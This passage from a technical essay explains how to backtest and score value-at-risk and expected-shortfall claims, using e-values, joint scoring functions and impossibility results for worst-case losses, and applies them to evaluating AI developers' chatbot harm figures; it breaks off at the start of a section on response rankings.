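Joint scores also allow a comparative backtest, which checks whether one forecaster's VaR and ES figures do better than another's on the same outcomes. Fissler and colleagues proposed using a Diebold-Mariano test, a method that dates from 1995. The evaluator scores both forecasters on every outcome, takes the difference between their average scores, and divides it by its estimated standard deviation. A value far from zero is evidence that one forecaster is better. When successive scores are correlated, the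 estimated standard deviation has to account for the correlation, as *Forecasting and Backtesting Gradient Allocations of Expected Shortfall* (2024) does. Scores for several responses from one conversation would need the same adjustment.

In banking, the two forecasters are a bank's internal model and a standard method that the regulator accepts. The regulator can assume that the internal model is at least as good as the standard one and fail the bank only if the data contradict this, or it can apply a stricter test, which assumes that the internal model is at most as good and passes the bank only if the data show it to be better. *Elicitability and backtesting* (2016) points out that the stricter test controls the chance of replacing an established model with an inferior one. Fissler and colleagues combine the two tests into three zones: green if the internal model is significantly better,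 red if it is significantly worse, and yellow if neither is established. They compare the stricter test to drug approval, where a company has to show that its product works.

Williams and colleagues similarly compared their simulated forecasts of failure rates with the rates of OpenAI's previous model. A developer could do the same for tail risk by using the previous model's VaR and ES as the standard forecast.

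Fissler and colleagues tested the idea in a simulation. Each day, the simulation draws a number μ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, then the day's return from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. An informed forecaster knows μ. An uninformed one knows only that returns have mean 0 and variance 2 over the long run. Both report correct figures given what they know. They ran the simulation 10,000 times, with 250 days in each run, about a year of trading. They set α to 1% for the tests of VaR alone and 2.5% for the tests involving ES. The absolute tests check the internal model's figures without comparing them with a rival's.

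| Test | Informed internal model: green | Uninformed internal model: green | Uninformed internal model: red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute, VaR | 89.35% | 89.33% | 0.00% |
| Absolute, ES | 93.62% | 93.80% | 0.02% |
| Comparative, VaR | 88.23% | 0.00% | 88.23% |
| Comparative, VaR and ES | 87.22% | 0.00% | 87.22% |

The uninformed model passes the absolute tests as often as the informed one, because its figures are correct on average over all days. The comparative tests put it in the red zone in almost nine runs out of ten. Similarly, for the chatbot, a forecaster who reports (5, 6.25) for every prompt is correct for the pooled prompts and has an expected logarithmic score of 1.833. A forecaster who reports (5, 5) for steady prompts and (0, 5) for erratic ones has a lower, and therefore better, expected score of 1.609.

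This is good evidence that joint scores favor better information, but weaker evidence that they can detect a wrong ES. In the simulation, μ shifts the whole distribution from day to day, and the comparison based on VaR alone did just as well. The test is much less powerful when the forecasters differ only about the size of the worst losses. Suppose one forecaster correctly reports (5, 6.25) for the chatbot and a rival reports (5, 5), which puts ES 20% too low. With 250 responses and the logarithmic score, a test at the 5% level favors the correct forecaster only if at least eight responses have a loss of 10, which happens about 29% of the time. With 1,000 responses, the test favors the correct forecaster about 91% of the time. If no loss in the test set exceeds the reported VaR, the lower ES report gets the better score whatever H is.

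### When the ranking misleads

Strict consistency guarantees that the true report has the best expected score. It gives no guarantee about two reports that are both wrong. Fissler and Ziegel (2018), in *Order-Sensitivity and Equivariance of Scoring Functions*, cite work by Andrew Patton showing that the ranking of two imperfect forecasts can depend on which strictly consistent score the evaluator uses, even with unlimited data. The chatbot provides an example:

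| Report (VaR, ES) | Expected score, H(e) = ln e | Expected score, H(e) = −1/e |
|---|---|---|
| (5, 6.25), the truth | 1.833 | −0.160 |
| (5, 5) | 1.859 | −0.150 |
| (5, 8) | 1.861 | −0.152 |

The logarithm slightly favors forecasters who understate ES, and −1/e favors those who overstate it. Since most real forecasts are imperfect, choosing H partly means deciding which error is worse. For a safety claim, understating the tail is usually more dangerous, which is a reason to prefer a function like −1/e. Fissler and Ziegel recommend choosing the score before anyone looks at the data and telling the forecasters what it is. Otherwise a developer could try several valid scores and publish the most flattering one.

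A good joint score also doesn't prove that the ES report is good, because the score combines errors in VaR and ES. Suppose one forecaster reports (5.5, 6.25), with the right ES and a VaR that is 10% too high. Another reports (5, 5), with the right VaR and an ES that is 20% too low. Under the logarithmic score, where lower is better, the first has an expected score of 1.893 and the second 1.859, so the forecaster with the wrong ES ranks higher. Someone who cares only about ES would want the opposite ranking, and critics of ES can fairly say that the joint score measures something somewhat different from what they asked about.

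An evaluator can reduce this problem by giving every forecaster the same threshold v and scoring only their ES reports against it. An error in v can only raise the best ES report, which makes the report more cautious, but the increase can still be large.

Scores for different systems are not comparable, because a perfect forecaster's expected score is H(ES), which is lower for a safer system. For example, suppose H = ln and a system's true ES is 2. A forecaster who reports the right VaR but an ES of 3 gets an expected score of about 0.77, far better than the 1.833 of a perfect forecaster for the example chatbot. A fair ranking needs at least two forecasts of the same system, and a regulator who receives one figure from one developer may not have a second.

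## Testing a reported expected shortfall without ranking forecasts

A regulator with only one developer's reported ES has no other forecast to rank it against, but can still check whether the outcomes are consistent with it. Defenders of ES argue that scoring functions exist to compare forecasts, so the lack of one for ES doesn't matter when testing a single figure.

### The dispute in banking

Bank regulators were the first to debate whether ES can be backtested. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which issues international guidelines on bank capital, requires banks to backtest their models and has moved from VaR to ES as its measure of market risk. In December 2014, Carlo Acerbi and Balázs Székely published tests of ES in the magazine *Risk* that need no scoring function. Some people had concluded that such backtests were impossible because ES alone has no strictly consistent scoring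 function, and a month earlier the magazine had run an article titled "Back-testing expected shortfall: mission possible?". Fissler and colleagues prefer comparative backtests but agree that ES can be backtested without a scoring function.

An absolute backtest of this kind uses a statistic whose distribution the evaluator knows if the reported figures are correct. The evaluator rejects the figures if the observed value would be very unlikely under that distribution. The example chatbot has a VaR of 5 and an ES of 6.25 at α = 10%. Suppose the developer reports the right VaR but an ES of only 5.5. Since ES is VaR plus the average excess over VaR divided by α, an ES of 5.5 implies an average excess of 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 per response. The true average is 0.125, because 2.5% of responses have a loss of 10, which is 5 above VaR.

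It is hard to know how far above 0.05 the average could land by chance. If a bank supplies a full forecast distribution, we can estimate this by simulation. A VaR and an ES alone are not enough, because with the same VaR and ES, the average fluctuates more if the excess comes from a few huge losses. *On E-Backtesting* (Oestmann and Dickhaus, 2026) notes that many proposed ES backtests rely on restrictive assumptions, work only for a sample size fixed in advance, or have the right error rate only in very large samples.

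### Betting against the claim

A newer method avoids these problems by treating the test as a series of bets. It uses e-values, which *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2025) defines as nonnegative test statistics whose expected value is at most one if the hypothesis is true. Someone who bets $1 against a true hypothesis and is paid the e-value in dollars therefore makes no profit on average.

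The evaluator starts with a wealth of 1 and stakes a share λ of current wealth on each response, so a response with e-value e multiplies wealth by 1 − λ + λe. If the claim is true, the chance that wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, by Ville's inequality, so the evaluator can check the results after every response and stop at any time. The bound holds for any rule that sets each stake before the outcome is known.

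Qiuqi Wang, Ruodu Wang and Johanna Ziegel introduced a statistic of this kind for ES in *E-backtesting* (2026). For a reported VaR of z, a claimed ES of r and an outcome y, it is

e = max(y − z, 0) / (α(r − z)).

The numerator is the excess of the loss over the reported VaR, z, and the denominator is the average excess that the claim implies. If z is the true VaR, the actual average excess is α(ES − z), so the mean of the statistic is (ES − z)/(r − z). This is at most 1 whenever the true ES is at most r.

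For the claim of 5.5, a loss of 10 gives e = 5/0.05 = 100, and every other response gives 0. The mean is 0.025 × 100 = 2.5, so betting against this claim is profitable on average. The constant stake that makes wealth grow fastest in the long run is about 1.5% of wealth. A loss of 10 then multiplies wealth by 2.5, and any other response reduces it by 1.5%. The logarithm of wealth grows by 0.0080 per response on average, so wealth reaches 20 after roughly 370 responses.

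### Value at risk as a nuisance

The test still depends on VaR, although the evaluator may care only about ES. In terms of the earlier formula c(z), whose minimum over z is ES, the mean of the statistic for any reported z below r is

1 + (c(z) − r)/(r − z).

Suppose the developer correctly reports an ES of 6.25 but incorrectly reports a VaR of 4. Then c(4) is 10.5 and the mean is 2.89, so the evaluator will eventually reject a correct ES. If the developer reports a VaR of 6 instead, the mean is 4. A rejection therefore shows only that the reported ES, the reported VaR, or both are wrong.

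However, a developer who understates ES can't escape detection in the long run by also misreporting VaR. Since c(z) is never below the true ES, the mean exceeds 1 for every z if the true ES exceeds r.

A test that drops VaR and only counts losses above the claimed ES has no power against the chatbot's false claim. ES is at least as large as VaR, so if the claim is correct, at most a share α of losses exceed the claimed value. Here α is 10%, and only 2.5% of the chatbot's losses exceed the claimed 5.5.

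No other statistic computed from one outcome and the claimed ES works for all distributions either, as the steady and erratic prompts show. Both kinds have an ES of 5, so a valid statistic for the claim "ES is at most 5" must have a mean of at most 1 on each. Its mean on their equal pool is then also at most 1, so betting against the claim makes no money on average there, even though the pool's ES is 6.25 and the claim is false. Wang, Wang and Ziegel proved a general version of this result, and Oestmann and Dickhaus showed that two of its conditions were unnecessary.

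So the defenders of ES are only partly right, because the way ES behaves under pooling rules out both a scoring function and the simplest kind of sequential test.

### Testing without a VaR forecast

An evaluator can get around this by using many outcomes together. *E-Backtesting Expected Shortfall without Value-at-Risk Forecasts under Time-series Models* (Wang and Yu, 2026) computes the wealth the bets would have produced under each plausible VaR and keeps only the lowest. If the claim is true, the true VaR is among the candidates and the wealth computed with it rarely gets large, so the lowest wealth rarely does either.

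Their first method assumes that losses are independent draws from one distribution. The evaluator sets aside some early losses to compute a lower confidence bound for VaR. The candidates are all values from that bound up to the claimed ES. To allow for the small chance that the bound is wrong, the evaluator caps the wealth and divides it by a constant slightly above 1. In their simulations, the bound fails at most 0.1% of the time, the cap is 40, and the divisor is 1.04.

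For the chatbot, with 200 responses set aside, the bound is almost certain to be exactly 5, because half of all responses are tied there. Among candidates from 5 to 5.5, the true VaR of 5 always has the lowest wealth. Besides the 200 set aside, the evaluator needs only slightly more further responses, about 380 instead of 370.

The second method is for time series and assumes an AR-GARCH model, which is common in finance. In this model, each day's expected loss depends on the previous loss, and its volatility depends on how far recent losses were from their expected values. The evaluator takes the lowest wealth over all permitted model parameters and all VaR values. The guarantee requires that some fixed set of parameters describes how VaR changes over time, and that the claimed ES stays at least a small margin above VaR. It doesn't require the tail to have a particular shape.

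Wang and Yu measured the reduction in power by simulating 1,000 runs for each kind of loss, with α = 2.5%, 500 monitored losses and reports that understated the tail part of ES by 10%. All figures below come from the time-series method, with the same bets in each column.

| Share of runs in which wealth reaches 10 | VaR and model parameters unknown | Only VaR unknown | Both known |
|---|---|---|---|
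| Independent losses, normal | 31.8% | 37.3% | 56.7% |
| Independent losses, heavy-tailed | 4.9% | 6.3% | 7.6% |
| AR-GARCH losses, normal | 27.7% | 34.9% | 53.8% |
| AR-GARCH losses, heavy-tailed | 6.3% | 8.5% | 10.6% |

Not knowing VaR lowers the test's power a good deal when losses are normal. Heavy tails lower it far more, and even an evaluator who knows everything else detects the error in only about a tenth of the heavy-tailed runs.

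They also applied the time-series method to daily losses on the NASDAQ Composite index from 2005 to 2021. Against ES forecasts that assumed normally distributed shocks, the method's wealth reached 10 after 363 trading days. Three methods that also used the VaR forecasts took between 480 and 714 days. The comparison shows that the choice of stakes can matter as much as having a VaR forecast. It doesn't show that ignoring VaR helps, because the methods also bet differently.

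### Thresholds and sample sizes

The threshold of 20 is set for the worst possible case, so it is usually stricter than necessary. In 2021, Glenn Shafer suggested a lower threshold of 1/√a − 1 for an error rate of a, which is about 3.5 when a is 5%. Oestmann and Dickhaus tested it on correct forecasts with α = 1% and up to 1,000 observations. Across normal, heavy-tailed and several other loss distributions, wealth reached 3.5 in 2.9% to 3.7% of runs and 20 in less than 0.2%. They recommend the lower thresholds.

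These simulations don't guarantee low error rates. Suppose the chatbot's developer correctly reports (5, 6.25), and the evaluator stakes 1.5% of wealth on every response indefinitely. Each loss of 10 now has an e-value of 40 and multiplies wealth by about 1.6. Because the bet is exactly fair and wealth eventually shrinks toward zero, the probability that wealth ever reaches 3.5 is between 18% and 29%. The simulations had much lower error rates partly because the stakes adapted to past outcomes and monitoring ended after 1,000 observations. A threshold of 20 is safer for a published accusation against a developer.

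The number of observations needed depends heavily on how the excess is distributed. In each row below, the chatbot's true VaR is 5 and its true ES is 6.25, but the developer claims an ES of 5.5.

| Losses above 5 | e-value of such a loss | Best constant stake | Responses to reach a wealth of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.25 in 10% of responses | 25 | 6.25% | about 90 |
| 10 in 2.5% of responses | 100 | 1.5% | about 370 |
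| 130 in 0.1% of responses | 2,500 | 0.06% | about 9,500 |

The first row is the best case. Oestmann and Dickhaus prove that, for a given VaR and a given error in ES, wealth can grow fastest when exactly a share α of losses exceed VaR and those losses are all equally large. They use this case to plan sample sizes. If a developer reports only half of the true gap between VaR and ES, an evaluator who wants an 80% chance of reaching a wealth of 20 needs about 460 observations at α = 5%, 2,400 at 1% and 25,000 at 0.1%. The required number grows roughly in proportion to 1/α, and halving the error roughly quadruples it.

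Realistic losses require more observations. With normal losses, detecting the same error takes about 1,200 observations at α = 5% and more than 6,000 at α = 1%. But VaR and ES are close together for normal losses at α = 1%, so halving the gap between them makes the reported ES only about 6% too low.

The evaluator also must choose stakes without knowing the true distribution, usually by finding the stake that would have done best on past outcomes. That works poorly if the forecasts understate the risk in bursts. In one simulation, the volatility of losses rose and fell while the forecasts stayed constant. Wealth reached 20 in 2.8% of runs when the evaluator set stakes using all past data, and in 18.8% when it used only the last 50 observations. Attacks on a chatbot may also come in bursts, which would favor using only recent observations.

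### Passing the test is not proof of safety

Failing to reject a claim doesn't confirm it. Fissler and colleagues quote the statistician Ronald Fisher's remark that the null hypothesis "is never proved or established". Even with the best constant stake, the test fails to reject the false claim of 5.5 after 250 responses about 60% of the time, so a developer who wants to pass benefits from having fewer responses tested.

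Certification needs the opposite null hypothesis, that ES is at or above some limit r. The developer or evaluator then has to collect enough evidence to reject it, and less testing makes a certificate harder to get. The bet has to pay off when losses are low, which is possible if nobody disputes that the loss can never exceed some maximum B. Choose a threshold v in advance and use

e = (B − max(y, v)) / (B − v − α(r − v)).

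The mean of this statistic is at most 1 whenever ES is at least r, because c(v) is never below ES. This holds even if v isn't the true VaR. A bad choice of v makes the certificate harder to obtain but doesn't invalidate it.

For the chatbot, take v = 5 and suppose the developer wants to certify that ES is below 7. It is in fact 6.25. The number of responses needed to reach a wealth of 20, with the best constant stake, depends on B:

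| Known maximum loss B | Responses needed |
|---|---|
| 10 | about 890 |
| 100 | about 4,000 |
| 1,000 | about 40,000 |

The chatbot is the same in all three rows and never has a loss above 10. The evaluator needs more data only because a larger B allows for worse losses that the sample might have missed. For large B, the number of responses needed grows in proportion to B.

Without a limit on the loss, no amount of data is enough to certify a chatbot's ES reliably. Suppose a rule certifies the chatbot after 10,000 responses. If the chatbot were changed so that one response in a million had a loss of 10 million, its ES would rise to about 106, but 99% of samples of 10,000 responses would not contain the new loss and would look just like samples from the original chatbot. The rule must therefore certify the dangerous version almost as often as the safe one. For any sample size, making the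 new loss rarer and larger brings the two rates arbitrarily close. An assumption-free rule that certifies unsafe systems at most 5% of the time can thus certify a safe system at most 5% of the time.

Oestmann and Dickhaus use a similar construction to show that no sample size guarantees detection of an understated ES when losses are unbounded. In their case, the evaluator only risks missing an understatement, and the 5% limit on false accusations still holds. The two cases differ because an excess over VaR can't fall below zero but may have no upper limit. Without knowing the maximum loss, the evaluator can therefore refute a low reported ES but can't certify one.

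A known limit on a higher moment of the loss, such as its average square, can replace the assumption of a strict maximum. Wang and Yu cite Shubhada Agrawal, Wouter Koolen and Sandeep Juneja, who used such a limit to obtain confidence bounds for ES that stay valid at any stopping time. The limit still has to come from outside the data, because a finite sample can't establish it.

### Applying this to an AI developer's figure

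The method for independent losses suits AI evaluation better than finance. Wang and Yu call independence impractical for financial data, but an evaluator with access to a model can draw prompts at random from an agreed pool. The AR-GARCH method suits AI evaluation less well, because there is little reason to expect chatbot harm to follow a model of market volatility.

If the developer also publishes VaR, the evaluator can use the simpler test and doesn't have to set responses aside. The developer must also fix the prompt pool, the judge and α before testing starts. The developer must make a new claim for each new version of the model, but the evaluator can carry over the accumulated wealth, because the guarantee still holds when the reported figures change, as long as the developer sets them before the outcomes are observed. A large final wealth is then evidence that at least one of the claims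 was wrong.

To test a claim about the whole pool, the evaluator must also choose each stake before seeing the prompt. Suppose the developer correctly reports (5, 6.25) for the pool of steady and erratic prompts. On erratic prompts alone, the statistic is 40 in 5% of cases, so its mean is 2. An evaluator who bets only on erratic prompts will eventually reject a correct claim. The same problem can occur in deployment, where similar prompts may arrive together and the evaluator can use past traffic to predict which kind is coming.

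A certificate needs a maximum loss, B, and a judge with a fixed grading scale supplies one. If the highest grade is 1, then B = 1. But the certificate then covers only the grades, and a catastrophe can get the same top grade as a much smaller loss. Losses measured in money or deleted files have no built-in maximum. For an agent that makes payments, a hard cap on total spending would limit direct financial losses, as long as the agent can't get around the cap.

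Banks also have a reason not to overstate their risk, since a higher ES means holding more capital. An AI developer may have no such reason and could pass the first kind of test by claiming a very high ES. The published figure is informative only if a high value has consequences, such as restrictions on release. A regulator that rejects a figure must also decide what to use instead. In banking, a standardized method replaces an internal model that fails its backtest, although Fissler and colleagues warn that the replacement may fail too, or even be worse.

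## What no scoring rule can detect: worst cases and the far tail

Some safety claims are about the worst case, not an average over a tail. A developer might claim that a payment agent can never lose more than $10,000, or that a chatbot never gives working weapon instructions. Brehmer and Strokorb prove that no scoring function can elicit the worst case, and that eliciting other numbers alongside it generally doesn't help. Even a forecast of the whole distribution can get the worst case badly wrong and still score almost as well as a correct forecast.

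### Properties that depend on the worst part of a mixture

A max-functional is a property whose value on a mixture is the larger of its values on the two parts:

T((1 − λ)F₀ + λF₁) = max(T(F₀), T(F₁)) for every λ strictly between 0 and 1.

The worst possible loss is an example. If coding prompts never lead to a loss above 10 but medical prompts can lead to a loss as high as 1,000, the worst possible loss over all traffic is 1,000, even if only one prompt in a billion is medical. Whether a failure can happen at all is another example, with the value 1 if it can and 0 if it can't.

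A less obvious example is the tail index, γ, which describes how slowly a heavy tail decays. For large x, the chance of a loss above x shrinks roughly like x^(−1/γ). With γ = 0.5, doubling x makes such a loss four times as rare, and with γ = 1 only twice as rare. When two heavy tails are mixed, the one that decays more slowly eventually dominates, however small its weight. ES is infinite if γ is above 1, and also if γ equals 1 when the tail is an exact power law.

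Max-functionals pass the convex-level-set test, because if both parts have the value t, so does the mixture. Brehmer and Strokorb therefore needed a different proof. Suppose that S is a strictly consistent scoring function for the worst possible loss, which is 10 under F₀ and 1,000 under F₁. Compare the reports 10 and 1,000 on the mixture F_λ = (1 − λ)F₀ + λF₁:

D(λ) = S̄(10, F_λ) − S̄(1,000, F_λ).

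Expected scores on a mixture are weighted averages, so D is a straight line in λ. It is negative at λ = 0, where 10 is the correct report, and positive at λ = 1, where 1,000 is correct. It is zero somewhere in between, where the two reports have the same expected score. But the worst possible loss of that mixture is 1,000, so the report of 1,000 would have to score strictly better. This is a contradiction, so S can't exist.

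The same argument covers any non-constant property that takes only finitely many values. So the worst grade a five-grade judge would ever give is not elicitable either, and neither is the answer to "can this ever happen?"

### Adding more numbers to the report

ES can be scored when it is reported with VaR, but the worst loss can't be scored even when it is reported with both. Take two chatbots with a VaR of 5 and an ES of 6.25 at α = 10%. One has a loss of 10 in 2.5% of responses, the other has a loss of 130 in 0.1%, and neither has any other loss above 5. Every mixture of the two also has a VaR of 5 and an ES of 6.25, but its worst loss is 130. The straight-line argument applies to the reports (5, 6.25, 10) and (5, 6.25, 130), so no scoring function elicits all three numbers together.

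The elicitation complexity of a property is the smallest number of jointly elicitable quantities from which one can compute it. For ES it is two. Brehmer and Strokorb prove that it is infinite for the tail index, and also for the worst loss if that loss could be arbitrarily large.

The proof assumes that some list of companions works, then changes one companion at a time by mixing two distributions that differ only in that companion. Throughout the mixing, the max-functional stays at the larger of its two end values, so it is constant as the companions vary within a whole region of possible reports. Mixing a little of any other distribution into one from this region keeps the result inside the region, so no distribution can have a higher value than the one found there. That is impossible if the max-functional has no highest value.

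The theorem requires that each companion be elicitable by itself and change continuously as one distribution replaces another in a mixture, and that the possible reports fill a region of full dimension. The pair of VaR and ES fails the first requirement, so the results "two" and "infinite" don't hold under quite the same conditions. Brehmer and Strokorb expect that a more technical proof could relax this requirement, but they don't give one.

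There is also an exception when the property can reach its highest possible value, as it can with a five-grade judge. The frequency of each grade is elicitable, and these frequencies determine the worst grade that occurs. However, the worst grade jumps when the frequency of the most severe grade goes from zero to one in a billion, and no realistic test set can distinguish the two.

### Forecasting the whole distribution

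A forecaster could instead report the whole distribution, from which anyone can read off the worst loss. Let G be the true distribution and F a wrong one, and suppose the forecaster reports F_λ = λF + (1 − λ)G. Write S̄(P, Q) for the expected score of the forecast P when outcomes follow Q. For any proper scoring rule with finite expected scores, Brehmer and Strokorb show that

S̄(F_λ, G) − S̄(G, G) ≤ (λ / (1 − λ)) × (S̄(G, F) − S̄(F, F)).

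The left side is the score that the forecaster loses by mixing in F. The last bracket on the right is what a forecaster would lose by reporting G if F were the truth. That loss doesn't depend on λ, so the bound shrinks to zero with λ. The proof uses the definition of a proper rule twice, first for F_λ being the best forecast when outcomes follow F_λ, and then for F being the best when they follow F.

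The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, is a common rule for numerical outcomes. It takes the forecast probability that the loss is at most z, computes its squared error, and adds up these errors over all z:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz.

The chatbot in the earlier example has a loss of 10 in 2.5% of responses, 5 in 50% and 0 otherwise. Forecasting the true distribution gives an expected CRPS of about 1.37. A rival forecast differs only by giving a loss of 1,000 a probability λ of one in a million, so its worst loss is a hundred times too high. The inequality limits the rival's disadvantage in expected score to about 0.001. The actual disadvantage is about a billionth, because for this score it shrinks with the square of λ.

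For safety, the opposite mistake, leaving out a catastrophe that could really happen, matters more. The expected CRPS penalty is again one billionth. Under the log score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability or density given to the outcome, a forecaster who called the catastrophe impossible would get an infinite penalty if it happened. But if the true chance is one in a million, a forecaster who says one in a billion has an expected penalty only about 0.000006 higher than one who gives the true chance. Until the catastrophe happens, the forecaster who understates the risk has a slightly better average score.

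*Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2024) shows that using several scoring rules at once doesn't solve the problem. If a set of rules always included one that gave at least some minimum penalty for too heavy a tail, the set's penalties for too light a tail would have no upper limit, however small the error. Such a set couldn't rank two imperfect forecasts, which is the main use of scoring rules.

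Allen and colleagues propose checking calibration in the tail instead. Losses should exceed a high threshold as often as the forecasts imply, and by amounts that match the forecasts. Both checks are necessary because a forecaster can be right about how often large losses occur but wrong about how large they are. Their definition lets the threshold rise toward the worst possible loss, but an evaluator can only check thresholds that some of the data exceed.

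The same limits apply to machine-learning models that output whole distributions. In *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models*, Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel (2026) fine-tuned such models with various proper scoring rules and found that the choice of rule changed the models' performance. They warn that models with nearly equal expected scores can still have very different far tails.

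### The Brier score and the log score for rare failures

The choice of score still matters a lot for failures that are rare but do occur in testing. Suppose a system fails once in 1,000 responses, and one forecaster predicts that rate while another predicts once in 100,000. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The Brier and log scores are both strictly proper here, so both favor the correct forecast on average.

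With n outcomes, the standard error of the average score difference is its standard deviation per outcome divided by √n. A one-sided test at the 5% level needs a difference of about 1.645 standard errors. The expected difference reaches that size when n = (1.645 × standard deviation / expected difference)²:

| Score | Expected difference per outcome | Standard deviation | Outcomes needed | Expected failures among them |
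|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.00000098 | 0.0000626 | about 11,000 | 11 |
| Log | 0.0036 | 0.146 | about 4,400 | 4.4 |

Even at these sample sizes, the test would detect the difference only about half the time. The normal approximation is also rough with so few failures, but counting failures directly gives a similar comparison. After 4,400 outcomes, the correct forecast has the better log score if at least one failure has occurred, which happens about 99% of the time. It has the better Brier score only if at least three have occurred, which happens about 81% of the time.

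The Brier score depends on the absolute difference between the two probabilities, which is small because both are close to zero. The log score depends on their ratio, which is 100. When the true rate is 1 in 1,000, a forecast of "never" even gets a better expected Brier score than a forecast of 1 in 400, because the squared error in the rate is 0.000001 for "never" and 0.00000225 for 1 in 400. *The problem with the Brier score* concludes from examples like this that the score encourages forecasts that are too close to zero and that evaluators shouldn't trust it for rare events.

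The Brier score still favors the true probability over every other forecast, so that conclusion is too strong in general. The choice between the two scores depends on which errors matter more. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) suggests that the log score may suit alarm systems where overconfidence could lead to deaths, and that the Brier score may suit cases where overconfidence is less dangerous. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends the log score to anyone who cares about the difference between very low and extremely low probabilities. Safety evaluators usually do, and Williams and colleagues used the log score for OpenAI's forecasts. However, a forecaster who gives a failure zero probability receives an infinite penalty if it happens even once, so evaluators may want to set a lowest permitted forecast in advance.

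With the log score, the data must still contain failures. If both rates were a thousand times lower, the log score would need about 4.4 million outcomes.

### The forecaster's dilemma

An evaluator who cares about disasters might grade forecasters only on the cases where a disaster happened. For a yes-or-no failure under the log score, a forecaster who gave failure probability p is penalized −log p in those cases, so the best strategy is to always predict failure with certainty. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) named this problem in *Forecaster's Dilemma* and simulated it with numerical outcomes.

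In their simulation, each outcome comes from a normal distribution with variance 2/3, whose mean μ itself varies from case to case. Overall, the outcomes follow a standard normal distribution. The "perfect" forecaster knows μ, the "unconditional" forecaster knows only the overall distribution, and the "extremist" knows μ but deliberately adds 2.5 to it. Lower scores are better:

| Forecaster | CRPS, all cases | CRPS, highest 5% of outcomes only | Tail-weighted CRPS, all cases |
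|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Unconditional | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but ranks first when only the highest outcomes are scored. Multiplying a proper score by a weight w(y) that depends on the outcome rewards forecasters for multiplying their honest density by the same weight. If w is zero below a threshold, the best-scoring forecast assigns no probability below it. The effect is strongest when outcomes are hard to predict. When μ largely determines the outcome, the perfect forecaster ranks first even on the extreme cases.

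Public judgments of forecasters often have this flaw. Lerch and colleagues mention the seismologists whom an Italian court convicted of manslaughter in 2012 for not warning the public about the L'Aquila earthquake. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted them in 2015. An AI company that reviews its risk forecasts only after serious incidents would likewise favor staff who always predict incidents.

The tail-weighted CRPS in the last column avoids the dilemma by putting the weight on thresholds instead of outcomes:

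∫ w(z)(F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz, with w(z) = 1 for z at or above a chosen r and 0 below it.

The score counts every case, including the many in which nothing extreme happened, so it penalizes the false alarms of a forecaster who always predicts disaster. It is proper but not strictly proper, because it can't distinguish forecasts that agree above r. *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (2021) offers a similar solution for single-number forecasts.

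Tail weighting doesn't get around the impossibility result, which covers every proper scoring rule with finite expected scores, weighted or not. It also may not make a comparison more sensitive. Lerch and colleagues compared a correct normal forecast with a wrong one that had heavier tails, using samples with about five observations expected beyond the threshold. For extreme thresholds, the ordinary log score detected the difference much more often than the weighted scores did. The difference between two log scores is a log likelihood ratio, and by the Neyman-Pearson lemma the likelihood-ratio test is the most powerful way to tell two fully specified distributions apart. The two forecasts also differed in the center, where the log score could use far more data. If two forecasts have the same density below the threshold, the difference between their scores is the same under the log score and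 its tail-weighted version, the censored likelihood score.

Tail weighting can be more useful in training, when the model can't fit the whole distribution well. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues, 2025) describes models trained to forecast wind speeds at 124 British weather stations. With the ordinary CRPS, the simplest model was well calibrated overall but gave too little probability to the highest speeds. Adding a tail-weighted CRPS to the training objective reduced its calibration error in the tail by 45% and raised its overall calibration error by 14%. A direct penalty on tail miscalibration reduced the tail error by 65% but almost tripled the overall error.

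### What a fixed tail level or a bounded scale can do

One way around the impossibility is to assume the shape of the tail. In *Scoring Rules with Normalized Upper Order Statistics for Tail Inference*, Bladt and Øhlenschlæger (2026) divide each of the k largest losses by the (k+1)th largest and score the ratios against a power law. If the tail follows a power law, this identifies the tail index as the sample grows and k becomes a smaller share of it. In simulations with a true index of 1 and rival values of 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5, the method was unreliable with 1,000 losses. With 100,000 losses from a heavy-tailed Fréchet distribution, it chose the true index almost every time. With as many losses from a Burr distribution, also heavy-tailed, it did so only when k was a small share of the sample.

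They also applied the method to 1,340 American car-injury claims, where indices of 0.8 and 1 scored almost equally well. Under an exact power law, ES is finite at an index of 0.8 but infinite at 1, so 1,340 claims were not enough to determine whether ES is finite. The method also can't detect a one-in-a-million catastrophe that is missing from the sample.

The more common reply is that a regulator doesn't need the worst loss or the tail index. Brehmer and Strokorb note that people often use these only as a step toward estimating a high quantile or ES, which are "less extreme" and easier to elicit. Mixing in a bad distribution with a tiny weight can make the worst loss or the tail index jump, but with α fixed, ES returns smoothly to its original value as the weight shrinks to zero. The joint score for VaR and ES also gives a wrong ES report a minimum penalty that depends only on the reported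 and true ES. No proper scoring rule can guarantee such a minimum for the worst loss.

Fixing α isn't enough if losses are unbounded, because a one-in-a-million loss of 10 million would raise the example chatbot's ES to about 106. A forecaster who left out this loss would lose only 0.00001 in expected CRPS, but about 13 points under the joint score with H = ln. Anyone who wants ES from a whole-distribution forecast should therefore use the joint score. Even then, the error would stay hidden until the loss occurred.

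A bounded scale also solves this problem. If losses lie between 0 and B, an overlooked outcome with probability λ can raise ES by at most λB/α. With grades from 0 to 1 and α = 1%, a one-in-a-million catastrophe adds at most 0.0001 to ES. ES is stable because the catastrophe gets the same top grade as much smaller failures, so ES doesn't reflect how much worse it is.

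## Why rankings of responses do not show how severe the worst ones are

Scoring functions, backtests and bounded scales all work on numerical losses, but developers often have only comparisons between responses. Some researchers argue that no amount of comparison data can replace the missing numbers. They are right about ES, because two policies (ways of responding to prompts, such as trained language models) can swap places in the ES ranking while every comparison of responses stays the same. VaR doesn't have this problem, which is a strong argument for using it.

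### What perfect comparisons determine

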